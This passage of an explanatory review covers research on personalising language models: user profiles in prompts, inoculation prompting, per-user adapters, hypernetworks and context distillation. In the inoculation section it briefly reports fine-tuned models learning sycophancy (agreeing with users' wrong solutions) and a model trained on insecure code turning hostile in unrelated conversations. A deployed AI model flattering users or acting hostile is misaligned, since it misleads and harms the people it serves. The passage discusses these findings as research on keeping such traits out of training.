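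Tang and colleagues see some benefit in this dependence. Personalisation made the model's scores on tests of safety, reasoning and factual accuracy vary by up to 10% between users, but leaving out the profile brought them back close to the baseline. An operator could therefore omit the profile when a request doesn't involve the user's preferences.

### Online shoppers with and without their profiles

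In *WikiPersonas*, the model lost all its personalisation when the prefix was removed. In *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a partial loss, which is harder to interpret. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict an Amazon shopper's next action. The data came from 49 real people, whose profiles drew on surveys and interviews about their background, personality and shopping habits. The model also saw the current web page and the shopper's earlier actions in the session, and had to give a reason for each prediction.

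The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the recorded actions, with reinforcement learning (RL), which has the model make its own predictions and rewards correct ones. They also tried SFT followed by RL. Each cell below gives the score with the correct profile, then the score without a profile. In the last row, the second score is instead the one with profiles shuffled between shoppers.

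| Training | Next action, accuracy | Action type, F1 | Detailed type, accuracy | Session outcome, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.32 → 10.20 | 33.43 → 33.10 | 25.72 → 26.05 | 41.11 → 35.88 |
| RL only | 24.72 → 26.27 | 31.17 → 31.20 | 39.58 → 41.13 | 40.51 → 32.46 |
| SFT only | 35.14 → 35.37 | 75.28 → 64.22 | 56.43 → 57.43 | 75.85 → 60.95 |
| SFT, then RL | 39.58 → 37.80 | 78.50 → 66.67 | 61.20 → 59.42 | 79.45 → 59.73 |
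| SFT, then RL (shuffled profiles) | 39.58 → 28.94 | 78.50 → 38.88 | 61.20 → 40.35 | 79.45 → 48.41 |

A predicted next action counts as correct only if every detail matches, including any text the shopper typed. The session outcome is whether the shopper buys or leaves without buying. F1 for a category combines the share of the model's predictions of that category that are right with the share of real cases it identifies. The F1 score for action types counts rare actions as much as common ones.

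After SFT and RL, removing the profile lowered the model's score on the session outcome by nearly 20 points, but its accuracy on the next action by only 1.78 points, or 16 of the 902 test actions. Only 40 of those actions were shoppers giving up, so the model could get many of them wrong without much effect on its overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues did find that it predicted them less well without the profile. Most clicks depend on the page and on what the shopper has just done, but whether she buys something or closes the browser depends more on how careful she is with money, which the profile may well mention.

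The small drop in accuracy does not show that the weights absorbed the rest of the profile. For the session outcome, the retained share is (59.73 − 35.88) / (41.11 − 35.88), or about 456%. The model has learned a great deal that it can use without the profile, but most of this is probably how people in general shop on Amazon. The earlier actions in the session, which remained in the prompt, also give some information about the shopper. As with tuned model B, a comparison with a model trained on other people would help to determine how much of the profile the weights absorbed.

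Shuffled profiles hurt performance far more than missing ones, so the model clearly used the text, even though the prompt told it not to rely on the profile. It might have read the profile as a description, or recognised it as belonging to one of 49 familiar shoppers and predicted that shopper's habits. With few users and long profiles, recognising the shopper would be an effective strategy. Testing the model on shoppers it had never encountered would help to distinguish these explanations.

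Wang and colleagues describe the ablation as removing the profile from the prompt, but in one caption they describe the version without profiles as a model trained without them. If they retrained it, the 20-point gap measures how much profiles help a model that has them during both training and testing, and a model trained with profiles might score even lower if they were then removed. The result for SFT alone is also uncertain, because its outcome score with the profile is 66.29 in the paper's main comparison instead of 75.85. With the lower figure, removing the profile would lower the score by about 5 points, not 15.

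The two weakest models predicted the next action slightly better without a profile. The long profile text may have mostly distracted the untrained model. The model trained only with RL had learned to click on almost everything and never predicted that a shopper would give up, so its outcome scores are weak evidence about the effect of profiles.

### A record that teacher and student share

A profile can change over time. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) have a model keep a list of beliefs about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise it as conversations accumulate. The entry for our user might be "prefers short, informal answers", with a confidence of 4. The model writes a new list for each stretch of conversation and then compares several lists, so that one odd session is less likely to overwrite an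 established preference.

The training method is self-distillation, in which one model plays both teacher and student. The student sees the conversation so far and the list of beliefs, H. The teacher sees the same material plus the user's next message, which often reveals what she thought of the answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

loss = KL( p(y | conversation, H) ‖ p(y | conversation, H, next message) )

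The better H records the user's preferences, the less training needs to store them in the weights. If H already contains our user's preference for short answers, the student and the teacher both answer briefly. Her next message, "great, thanks", barely changes the teacher's answer, so the divergence is close to zero and the weights hardly move. If H lacks the preference and she replies "too long", the teacher's answer becomes shorter, and the student learns from the difference. SDPO also learns from users' replies, but without maintaining a list of beliefs.

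The weights would take over the content of H only if the student had to match the teacher without seeing H. Here the student always sees H, so the loss never rewards it for storing that content in its weights. The student can learn how to turn a list of beliefs into a suitable answer, and it may also learn some of what the list omits.

The results fit this account. In one test, the model answered questions for users who had mentioned their preferences across several conversations. A judge preferred the tuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to the untrained model's in 67.7% of comparisons for users in the training data and 68.1% for new users. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models also did at least as well for new users as for users in the training data. As with the descriptions of famous people, training on a user's own data gave no visible advantage.

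In another test, the model inferred people's priorities from their earlier flight choices and predicted the next one. Without training, the smaller Qwen model was right 40.3% of the time, or 42.0% when it wrote and used its own list of beliefs. The tuned model reached 74.0%. When Hwang and colleagues gave the tuned model's final lists to the untrained model, it reached 48.8%, so the lists contained useful information that an untrained model could only partly use. But self-distillation on the raw history, without any list, reached 73.8%, so training accounts for most of the improvement in this case and the list for very little.

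Hwang and colleagues' main experiments always give the tuned model its list of beliefs, so they don't establish how much worse it would do without one. The loss function gives good reason to expect the model to depend on the list to some extent, but doesn't show how much.

### Inoculation prompting

If text in the prompt already accounts for a behaviour, training should put less of that behaviour in the weights. In 2025, two groups turned this idea into a technique for traits of the assistant rather than preferences of users. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered new questions in English, still often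 in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

A second experiment is closer to training on several users. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and a model trained on the mixture used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish half included the instruction during training, the model reliably answered in French when the instruction was absent. If profiles work in the same way, a model trained on some users with profiles and some without will take its default style from the users without profiles.

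Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. This resembles the shrinking push in the DPO example, and some of their other results support the explanation. Instructions worked only if they described the trait, and a similar-looking placebo had no effect. The researchers also taught a model that an assistant character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on such an association prevented learning only after the model had acquired the association. By the same logic, a clear description of a user's preferences should keep them out of the weights, but a new ID tag shouldn't, because the model can't use the tag to predict anything about her until it has learned whose it is.

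In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on four unwanted habits, including sycophancy. They trained a small Gemma model on maths problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution, which taught it to agree with wrong ones as well. Stating during training that the user's solution was correct usually reduced this. Such a statement describes the user's work, so it is a little closer to a user profile than an order to speak Spanish is. But the wording mattered, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

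Wichers and colleagues also found that the more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the better it usually kept the model from learning that trait. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure it. In a fifth, no instruction brought out the trait, so they couldn't use this measure to choose between instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many prompts also failed to bring out harmful traits, perhaps because the untrained model refused. Few models would refuse to be brief, so a profile containing a request for short answers should keep the model from learning brevity. A profile that lists only our user's job as a night-shift nurse probably wouldn't, because the model can't predict short answers from it.

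For a shared model whose users disagree, inoculation may add little, since opposite preferences largely cancel in the weights. It should matter more when engineers train on one user's data, or on users who mostly want the same thing. If they leave "likes short, informal answers" in the prompt while training on several hundred short, informal replies, the model may absorb that style much less than if they had deleted the line. The experiments on Spanish and sycophancy make this likely but don't demonstrate it for user profiles. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same replies, one with the profile in the prompt and one without, and then compare how they respond when neither is given the profile.

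Even when inoculation succeeds, the weights may still carry the trait. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it hostile in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation largely prevented this under an ordinary prompt, but a test prompt as mild as "You write insecure code" could still make the model hostile. Likewise, a model that gives our user long answers without her profile may have learned more about her than those answers show.

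## Adapters trained for one user, compared with profiles and history

When an adapter is trained for one user, other users' examples don't cancel out hers. If her profile is absent during training, her preferences can only be learned in the adapter's weights. Experiments are needed to measure how much of her preferences the adapter learns, and whether its answers are better than those a good profile would produce.

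### Training one adapter per user

The usual reference point is One PEFT Per User (OPPU), a method from 2024. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of techniques that includes LoRA. Engineers first adapt a model to a task, such as tagging films, with examples from many people. They then freeze it and train a new adapter for each user on her own history, a list of past requests x and the answers y that she wrote or chose:

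loss(Δ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; W + Δ), where Δ = BA

Here W stands for the frozen weights, and training changes only the thin matrices A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A and B at rank 8 contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with about 16.8 million in W. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) used 4.19 million numbers per user when they tested OPPU on Llama 2.

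This loss trains the adapter to imitate the user, which doesn't always produce the responses the user prefers. Someone who likes short answers may write long emails, and an adapter trained on them would learn to write at length. Most of the results below measure how closely a model reproduces what a person wrote, tagged or rated.

### A network that writes the adapter

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, replaced the separate training runs with a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Their method, Profile-to-PEFT (P2P), starts from a summary of the user's history and a few past entries that resemble the current request. An embedding model turns this text into a vector e. For each matrix m in each layer l that needs an adapter, the hypernetwork f then produces both thin matrices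 in a single pass:

(A, B) = f(e, m, l)

To train f, the researchers use it to generate an adapter from the earlier part of a user's history, attach the adapter to the model, and measure how well the model predicts that user's later answers. Over many users, f learns which adapters go with which profiles, so a new user's adapter needs no separate training.

P2P leaves the profile out of the prompt for the final answer, but it still depends on the user's text. It generates a new adapter for each request because its input includes history entries retrieved for that request. Deleting the user's history would therefore remove her preferences, just as deleting a profile from the prompt would. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, designed a version for phones that generates the adapter once from a user's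 examples and stores it, and only this version keeps her preferences in the weights between requests.

### Scores on the same tasks

*PROTTT* (Park, Bhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and a new one, ProTTT, on a small Qwen model with 600 million parameters. ProTTT gives every user the same starting adapter, then trains it further on the raw text of that user's history. To find a good starting adapter, the researchers trained the model on other users' histories, had it write each person's profile with no history in the prompt, and adjusted the starting adapter to reduce the model's errors.

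One task was to predict which replies would change a Reddit user's mind. Its score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a persuasive reply above an unpersuasive one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Another task was to predict how many stars a user gives a product. The last two columns of scores come from PersonaMem, the forerunner of *PersonaMem-v2*, and show the share of four-option questions answered correctly. Prompt lengths and times are for the Reddit task.

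| Method | Persuasion (AUC) | Rating error (stars) | Recommendations | New situations | Prompt tokens | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 0.466 | 2.103 | 0.273 | 0.088 | 748 | 15 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.475 | 0.892 | 0.273 | 0.140 | 18,900 | 274 ms |
| Five retrieved entries | 0.436 | 1.763 | 0.491 | 0.246 | 4,300 | 39 ms |
| Written profile | 0.411 | 2.981 | 0.309 | 0.123 | 1,100 | 16 ms |
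| Separate LoRA per user | 0.524 | 1.804 | 0.236 | 0.088 | 748 | 30 ms |
| P2P | 0.570 | 1.216 | 0.255 | 0.088 | 748 | 85 ms |
| P2P without the user | 0.571 | 1.236 | 0.255 | 0.088 | – | – |
| ProTTT | 0.624 | 0.767 | 0.327 | 0.298 | 748 | 26 ms |
| ProTTT without the user | 0.518 | 1.346 | 0.218 | 0.246 | – | – |

ProTTT did best on three of the four tasks, but the underlying model was so weak that the results partly reflect whether a method teaches the task at all. Always guessing three stars out of five would never be off by more than two stars, yet the untrained model was off by 2.103 on average, and by 2.981 when given a written profile. The PersonaMem scores are also based on few questions. The model got 27 of 55 recommendation questions right with retrieved entries and 18 with ProTTT. On the 57 questions about new situations, it got 14 right with retrieved entries and 17 with ProTTT.

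The separate LoRA was a poor example of an adapter trained for one user, so its scores are weak evidence about OPPU. Park and colleagues trained it to predict the next word of the user's history rather than her answers to requests, and 74% of its replies to ordinary chat prompts ran until they hit the length limit.

Text in the prompt does better with larger models. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Tan and colleagues found an average classification accuracy of 0.565 with a written profile, 0.568 with OPPU, 0.575 with the full history and 0.580 with P2P. One adapter shared by all users reached 0.522. For users unlike those in the training data, OPPU fell to 0.528, slightly below the shared adapter's accuracy for the same users, while the full history stayed at 0.575.

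Sui and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison of personalised weights with retrieved text, because both methods started from the same task-adapted model. Their tasks come from LaMP, a benchmark built from real people's writing and ratings. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's text shares with the user's.

| Task | Untrained model | Shared adapter | Shared adapter, retrieved history | OPPU | P2P |
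|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.032 | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.521 |
| News categories (accuracy) | 0.355 | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.804 |
| Product ratings (error) | 1.342 | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.215 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.137 | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.213 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.156 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.518 |
| Tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.131 | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.548 |

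OPPU clearly beat retrieved history on four tasks, nearly tied with it on tweets and lost to it on news categories. P2P did worse than OPPU on every task except news, but in Tan and colleagues' own tests P2P did better on average. Their ranking evidently depends on the model and the setup.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the measure. Augenstein and colleagues had a one-billion-parameter Gemma model write product reviews in the style of particular Amazon customers. The ROUGE-1 score (out of 100) was 33.06 with a small shared adapter, 32.57 with a shared adapter trained to use the customer's examples in the prompt, 33.27 with an adapter fine-tuned for each customer, and 34.08 with an adapter generated by a hypernetwork. But when they measured how well each model predicted the customer's actual words, the model with examples in the prompt did best and the one with the hypernetwork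 did worst. The fine-tuning was also limited to two training steps on eight examples per customer.

### What each route costs

Putting the full history in the prompt needs no preparation, but the model has to process it again for every request. In Park and colleagues' Reddit test, this added about 18,000 tokens and a quarter of a second to each request. Training ProTTT on each user's history took 2.82 seconds, which was offset after about twelve requests. Training the separate LoRA took 11.74 seconds, which was offset after about 48.

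Written profiles averaged 268 tokens in the same test and added less than a millisecond per request, so even ProTTT was slower. An adapter is therefore preferable to a profile only if it produces better answers or if the prompt space is needed for other uses.

P2P does most of its training at the start. In their own tests, Tan and colleagues needed 0.57 seconds to generate an adapter for a user with P2P and 20.44 seconds to train one with OPPU. Training P2P's hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds (about seven and a half hours), and they calculate that P2P saves time overall after 1,450 users. But P2P was the slowest adapter method in Park and colleagues' comparison because it generated a new adapter for every request.

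Memory is the tighter limit on a phone. Fine-tuning a model takes far more memory than using it to answer, so Augenstein and colleagues consider fine-tuning on a phone impractical. Their hypernetwork reuses the language model already on the phone and adds about 14 million parameters. The phone can delete these once the hypernetwork has generated the user's adapter, which has 630,000 parameters.

Separate adapters take a lot of storage when a company has many users. OPPU's adapters take about 8.4 megabytes each in Sui and colleagues' configuration, or 8.6 gigabytes for 1,024 users. LINEUP, Sui and colleagues' own method, shares one bank of adapter parts among all users and fits only eight numbers to each person. It needs about 151 megabytes for 1,024 users, nearly all of it shared, and it scored higher than OPPU on all six tasks.

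### How much of an adapter is personal

An adapter can raise a user's scores by learning her habits or by learning the task. The adapter shared by all users helps to separate these two effects. In Sui and colleagues' results, it accounts for between 62% (headlines) and 97% (ratings) of OPPU's total improvement over the untrained model. Learning the user's habits accounts for at most the rest, since extra training on anybody's data might also have improved the model's performance on the task.

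ProTTT's rows without the user show the starting adapter before it has trained on the user's history, so a similar subtraction gives the history's contribution. That was about two thirds of ProTTT's gain over the untrained model on persuasion, 43% on ratings and a quarter on new situations. For P2P, the history contributed practically nothing. In this setup, P2P's adapters had learned the tasks but nothing measurable about the users. Given an empty profile and history, P2P scored 0.571 on persuasion instead of 0.570, and its PersonaMem scores didn't change.

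Tan and colleagues' own controls are more favourable to P2P, though not uniformly. For users unlike those in the training data, shuffled profiles lowered P2P's classification accuracy from 0.581 to 0.535, close to the untrained model's 0.532. But random profiles lowered it only to 0.570, which kept more than three quarters of the gain over the untrained model.

The share of ProTTT's improvement attributed to learning about the user may be too high. Its starting adapter was not meant to be used on its own, and training on any Reddit user's posts might have helped it judge Reddit arguments. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues trained the starting adapter on persuasion judgements instead of profiles. It scored 0.724 without the user's history and 0.710 with it. Training on the task improved the score more than anything ProTTT had learned about the user.

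Another user's data, as used in the swap test, is a better control than no data. When Augenstein and colleagues gave the hypernetwork a different customer's examples, the review score fell from 34.08 to 31.93, below the shared adapter's 33.06, so the adapters did depend on who the customer was. But the 2.15-point gap overstates the benefit of the right adapter, because more than half of it comes from the wrong adapter scoring below the shared one. The right adapter scored 1.02 points above the shared adapter, which had gained 9.94 points over the untrained model.

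Sui and colleagues looked for a personal signal without training an adapter. From a user's history, they calculated which small change to the model's internal activations would have made the user's past answers more likely, after removing whatever was typical of each label. The same change tended to help on that user's new requests, for both film tags and news categories. Changes calculated from other people's histories helped less on average, even when those people had used matching labels. So a history contains something specific to its owner that carries over to new requests.

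They also found that users' adapters resemble one another. Thirty-two directions learned from other people's adapters, 0.8% of the directions available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the size of a new user's adapter, measured by its squared entries. The shared part can still be personal, since one direction might run from terse to wordy, with each user at her own place along it. LINEUP relies on this idea. It describes each user with eight numbers and also uses her history to select the shared parts. In a version without the eight numbers, selecting the candidate parts at random instead of based on her history lowered accuracy on film tags from 0.634 to 0.497.

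### Two users judging each other's models

If two users' models differ only in how well they do the task, both users should prefer the same one. If each prefers her own, general quality can't be the explanation. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, ran this test with a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging. It starts with a library of 16 to 29 adapters, each trained to do well on one measure of quality. A user chooses between pairs of answers, and the method estimates how much weight w she gives each measure, using the model

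P(she prefers answer A to B) = σ(w · d / τ)

where d contains the differences between the two answers' scores, τ allows for inconsistent choices, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO. The method starts from equal weights and averages over all the values of w that her choices leave plausible. It then mixes the library's adapters in those proportions, so nothing about the user enters the weights except these 16 to 29 numbers.

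The researchers picked two pairs of simulated users for each of three tasks: summarising X-ray reports, captioning images and writing stories. Both users in a pair judged the same outputs from both models, and in all six pairs each user preferred her own model. The mixtures had evidently picked up differences between the users. However, the same language model played each user when giving feedback and when judging, so it may have been more consistent than a person would be. In the only human check, one author judged outputs while following two different descriptions, and the result was the same.

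The experiment also compares mixed adapters with other ways of using the same choices. With 100 choices per user, the simulated users preferred models trained separately for them with DPO in 62% to 92% of decided comparisons. A written list of principles, inferred from the choices and placed in the untrained model's prompt, was about as good as the mixture for captions and stories. With 500 choices, the mixture beat the list in 60% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the task, perhaps because a short text stops improving once it covers the obvious preferences.

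### Adding history and a profile to an adapter

If an adapter had absorbed everything the model could learn from a user's history and profile, adding them to the prompt should not improve performance. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OPPU on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, first alone, then with retrieved history, and then with both retrieved history and a written profile.

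| Task | Shared adapter | OPPU | With history | With history and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 0.642 | 0.654 | 0.675 | 0.715 |
| News categories (accuracy) | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.809 | 0.817 |
| Film tags (accuracy) | 0.595 | 0.679 | 0.542 | 0.521 |
| Product ratings (error) | 0.286 | 0.218 | 0.223 | 0.250 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.195 |
| Paper titles (ROUGE-1) | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.491 |

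On citations, where the model predicts which paper a researcher would cite, absorption was clearly incomplete. OPPU barely improved on the shared adapter, and adding the text to the prompt then raised its score by 0.061. If the personal adapter had absorbed some of the text's content, the text should have helped OPPU less than it helped a model without a personal adapter. But without one, a profile with retrieved history added only 0.033, and a profile alone added 0.041. Benchmarks of this kind typically cover about 100 test users, so the differences between these gains could be due to a few questions, but there is no sign that the adapter made the text redundant.

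On film tagging, by contrast, OPPU scored 0.084 higher than the shared adapter, but adding the text pushed its score below the shared adapter's. Redundant text should leave the score unchanged, so complete absorption wouldn't explain the drop. If the adapter was trained without the text, the unfamiliar prompt may have hurt its performance. If it was trained with the text, the prompt may have kept the weights from learning some of the user's habits, as in the inoculation experiments. In either case, the lack of improvement from adding the text doesn't show that the weights already contained the same information.

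Adding text to the prompt can help even when an adapter has been trained well, because retrieval picks entries for the request at hand and a fixed adapter can't. Cao and colleagues built a system that puts no text in the prompt and instead uses one set of learned vectors for the user's lasting preferences and another computed from the past entries most relevant to the request. On citations, the vectors computed from relevant entries raised accuracy from 0.642 to 0.699, and adding the lasting ones raised it to 0.732. On film tags, accuracy rose from 0.595 to 0.657 and then to 0.751, so the lasting preferences mattered more there. Sui and colleagues similarly found that how much a given direction inside OPPU's adapters helped varied more between one user's requests than between users.

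### Style, facts and opinions

Retrieved text worked better than an adapter for recalling facts. On PersonaMem's 129 questions about facts the user had shared, the model answered 42 correctly with retrieved entries, 34 with ProTTT and 37 with no user information. None of these scores is far above the 32 expected by chance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that ProTTT helps less when an answer requires exact recall. Weights can still hold some facts. When asked to describe the user with no history in the prompt, a slightly weakened ProTTT adapter made 5.69 claims per description that the history supported, compared with 1.67 for the untrained model. ProTTT had an advantage over the other methods here because it had been trained on a similar task with other users.

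The case for adapters is strongest for tastes and habits of judgement. In all three studies that tested it, OPPU predicted product ratings more accurately than text in the prompt, with errors of 0.181, 0.218 and 0.281 stars against 0.216, 0.304 and 0.344 for the best prompt text. A reviewer's generosity shows in hundreds of ratings but may be hard to see in the few that fit in a prompt. These results don't show that adapters capture opinions on politics or religion equally well, and the Reddit task is poor evidence that they do, because training on the task alone achieved so much.

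The evidence on style is mixed. The hypernetwork performed best on reviews and Reddit posts in Augenstein and colleagues' tests, but in Tan and colleagues' tests on reviews, a written profile had the highest ROUGE-1 score, at 0.308 against 0.266 for OPPU and 0.247 for P2P. ROUGE-1 can't show which method best matches a customer's style, because naming the right product raises the score as much as sounding like the customer.

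Tan and colleagues also point out that each user in their data did only one task, so an adapter trained on someone's film tags was tested only on tagging more films. Our user wants short, informal answers to everything, and these benchmarks don't show whether an adapter trained on her emails would also shorten an explanation of her tax return.

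## Distilling a prompt or a user's replies into the weights

The adapters in the previous section learned from a user's own history, so their training covered only the kinds of task she had already done. Engineers who have a description of her preferences can generate training data for any task. In a method called context distillation, they put the description in a model's prompt, collect the model's answers to requests they choose, and train a copy of the model to give the same answers without the description. Because the description shapes the answers but is missing from the copy's prompt, the copy has to learn the preferences in its weights. Inoculation prompting has the opposite effect, because text in the prompt during training keeps a trait out of the weights.

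### From a fixed prompt to the weights

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method to give a model an assistant character. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. At 4,600 words, it took up space and computation on every request. They therefore trained a copy of the model to minimise

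loss = KL( p(X|C) ‖ q(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large general corpus, p is the original model and q is the copy. The original model with the prompt is the teacher, and the copy without it is the student. They start with identical weights, so at first the prompt is the only difference between them.

Fine-tuning a model on the prompt itself would have a different effect from distilling the prompt. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list predicts 64 only if the counting has already begun. Similarly, fine-tuning on the sentence "she likes short, informal answers" would mainly make a model more likely to write that sentence, whereas distilling it should make the model's answers short and informal.

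On many of the tests, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation lost something. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt shrank considerably when the researchers added a short prompt after training.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. In one experiment, the teacher received full instructions for ten language tasks and the student received only the raw input. Training raised the student's average score, which measures overlap with reference answers, from 9.0 to 34.7, closing about 75% of the gap to the teacher's 43.4. Much of the gain may have come from learning which task to do, since the raw input did not specify it. In personalisation,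 by contrast, the model still receives the user's request even when it lacks her profile.

Distillation can pass on only the effect that the context has on the teacher. When Snell and colleagues distilled explanations of why certain answers were right or wrong, the student tended to gain more on tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher more (a correlation of 0.75). A profile that barely changes the teacher's answers would therefore teach the student very little. The broad profiles that Hong and colleagues tested slightly lowered the quality of answers on average, so distilling them might teach the student to give worse answers.

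The context can also consist of examples. On a task of writing database queries, distilling eight examples from the teacher's prompt worked 9% better than training on them directly. A few replies that our user liked might likewise be more useful in the teacher's prompt than as training data, but none of these studies tested this for preferences.

Snell and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to the ID tags from which a shared model learned so little about famous people. They gave each of four tasks an index number, which the student saw instead of the instructions. They then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. The student reached 70% accuracy with the new numbers, compared with 81% for the teacher with instructions, and only 16% when given the wrong number. So a model can use a tag to retrieve something from its weights, at least when there are only four tags, and later distillation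 can replace what it retrieves.

This worked only because the researchers paired every number with every kind of input. When each number appeared with only one kind of input, accuracy was 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one, because the student had learned to recognise the input and largely ignored the number. A model trained with a tag for each user could likewise largely ignore the tags if one user mostly asks about cooking and another about law.

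The choice of training requests matters for a single user as well. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, warn that a model distilled on one request may overfit to it, so they define internalisation as distillation over many requests, which a language model usually writes. They train a hypernetwork to produce the adapter that distillation would produce. On questions about short passages, a model with such an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. The questions tested facts from documents, but a preference has to affect answers on subjects that the profile never mentions.

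### Letting the student answer first

In the original method, the student learns from text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own. If it opens with "Certainly! There are several factors to consider", it has already departed from the teacher's short answers, and its training included no examples of getting back to the point after such an opening.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student answer first. Training is called on-policy when it uses the model's own current answers. Their loss is

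loss = average over t of KL( q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(yₜ | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

for answers y that the student writes to x without the context c.

Suppose c says that our user likes short, informal answers, and x asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office. The student writes a complete answer without c. The teacher doesn't write one. It processes the profile, the question and the student's answer, and computes how probable each possible token would have been at every position. For simplicity, let the only possible first tokens be "Certainly" and "Yep". The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at this position is

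0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) ≈ 0.75

The training program averages the divergence over all positions and adjusts the student's weights to reduce that average. The student then answers another question. When its probabilities for the two tokens reach 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence at the first position has fallen to 0.04. The teacher's weights can stay fixed, or the teacher can be the student itself with c added to its prompt, so that both change together.

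The two distributions have also swapped places in the formula. The original order penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write, so a student that can't match the teacher exactly tends to spread its probability too widely. The reverse order penalises the student for writing things the teacher is unlikely to write, which encourages it to concentrate its probability on a few of the teacher's most probable answers.

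Ye and colleagues compared the two forms on system prompts that other researchers had optimised for particular tasks. The table shows the percentage of medical exam questions answered correctly.

| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Original distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
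| Qwen, 7 billion | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

The on-policy form did best with all three models. It also reduced performance on other tasks less. After training on a text game, a small Qwen model's score on a general test of instruction-following fell from 67.3 to 65.1 with the original form, but only to 67.1 with the on-policy form.

All the students in the table outperformed their teachers, with retained shares above 200% for the on-policy form. A student that had only absorbed the prompt should have roughly matched its teacher. The students were trained on questions from the same collection as the test, which may have improved their scores largely independently of the prompt. Distilling an irrelevant prompt on the same questions would show how much of the improvement came from this training.

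Both forms of the loss pull the student's q(y|x) towards the teacher's p(y|x,c), but neither constrains q(y|x,c), the student's distribution over answers when c is in its prompt. Context distillation therefore targets only the first of the two requirements for full absorption, which is that the model gives good answers without the profile.

### The user's next message as context

A user who never writes a profile still reveals her preferences when she replies "too long" or asks for a less formal version. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses such replies in place of a profile. Its method is SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), compared earlier with Hwang and colleagues' method.

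The model answers a request x with y, and the user responds with a message o. The training program then puts o into the prompt ahead of the answer, labelled as a future user message that should guide the response. With this prompt, the model acts as the teacher and computes how probable it now finds each token of the answer it has already given. The advantage of token i is

Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

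This is the same comparison used earlier to measure a profile's effect, with the user's reply in place of the profile. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The paper shows the advantages as colours, so the probabilities below are invented:

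| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is, wet, full stop (each) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The mistake was to continue after "YES", so training mainly penalises the comma, making it less likely there and the alternatives, chiefly ending the answer, more likely. The words after the comma are penalised less because, once the comma is there, even a model that had read the complaint would probably finish the sentence in much the same way. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

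The method amounts to on-policy distillation with o as the context. Its full loss is

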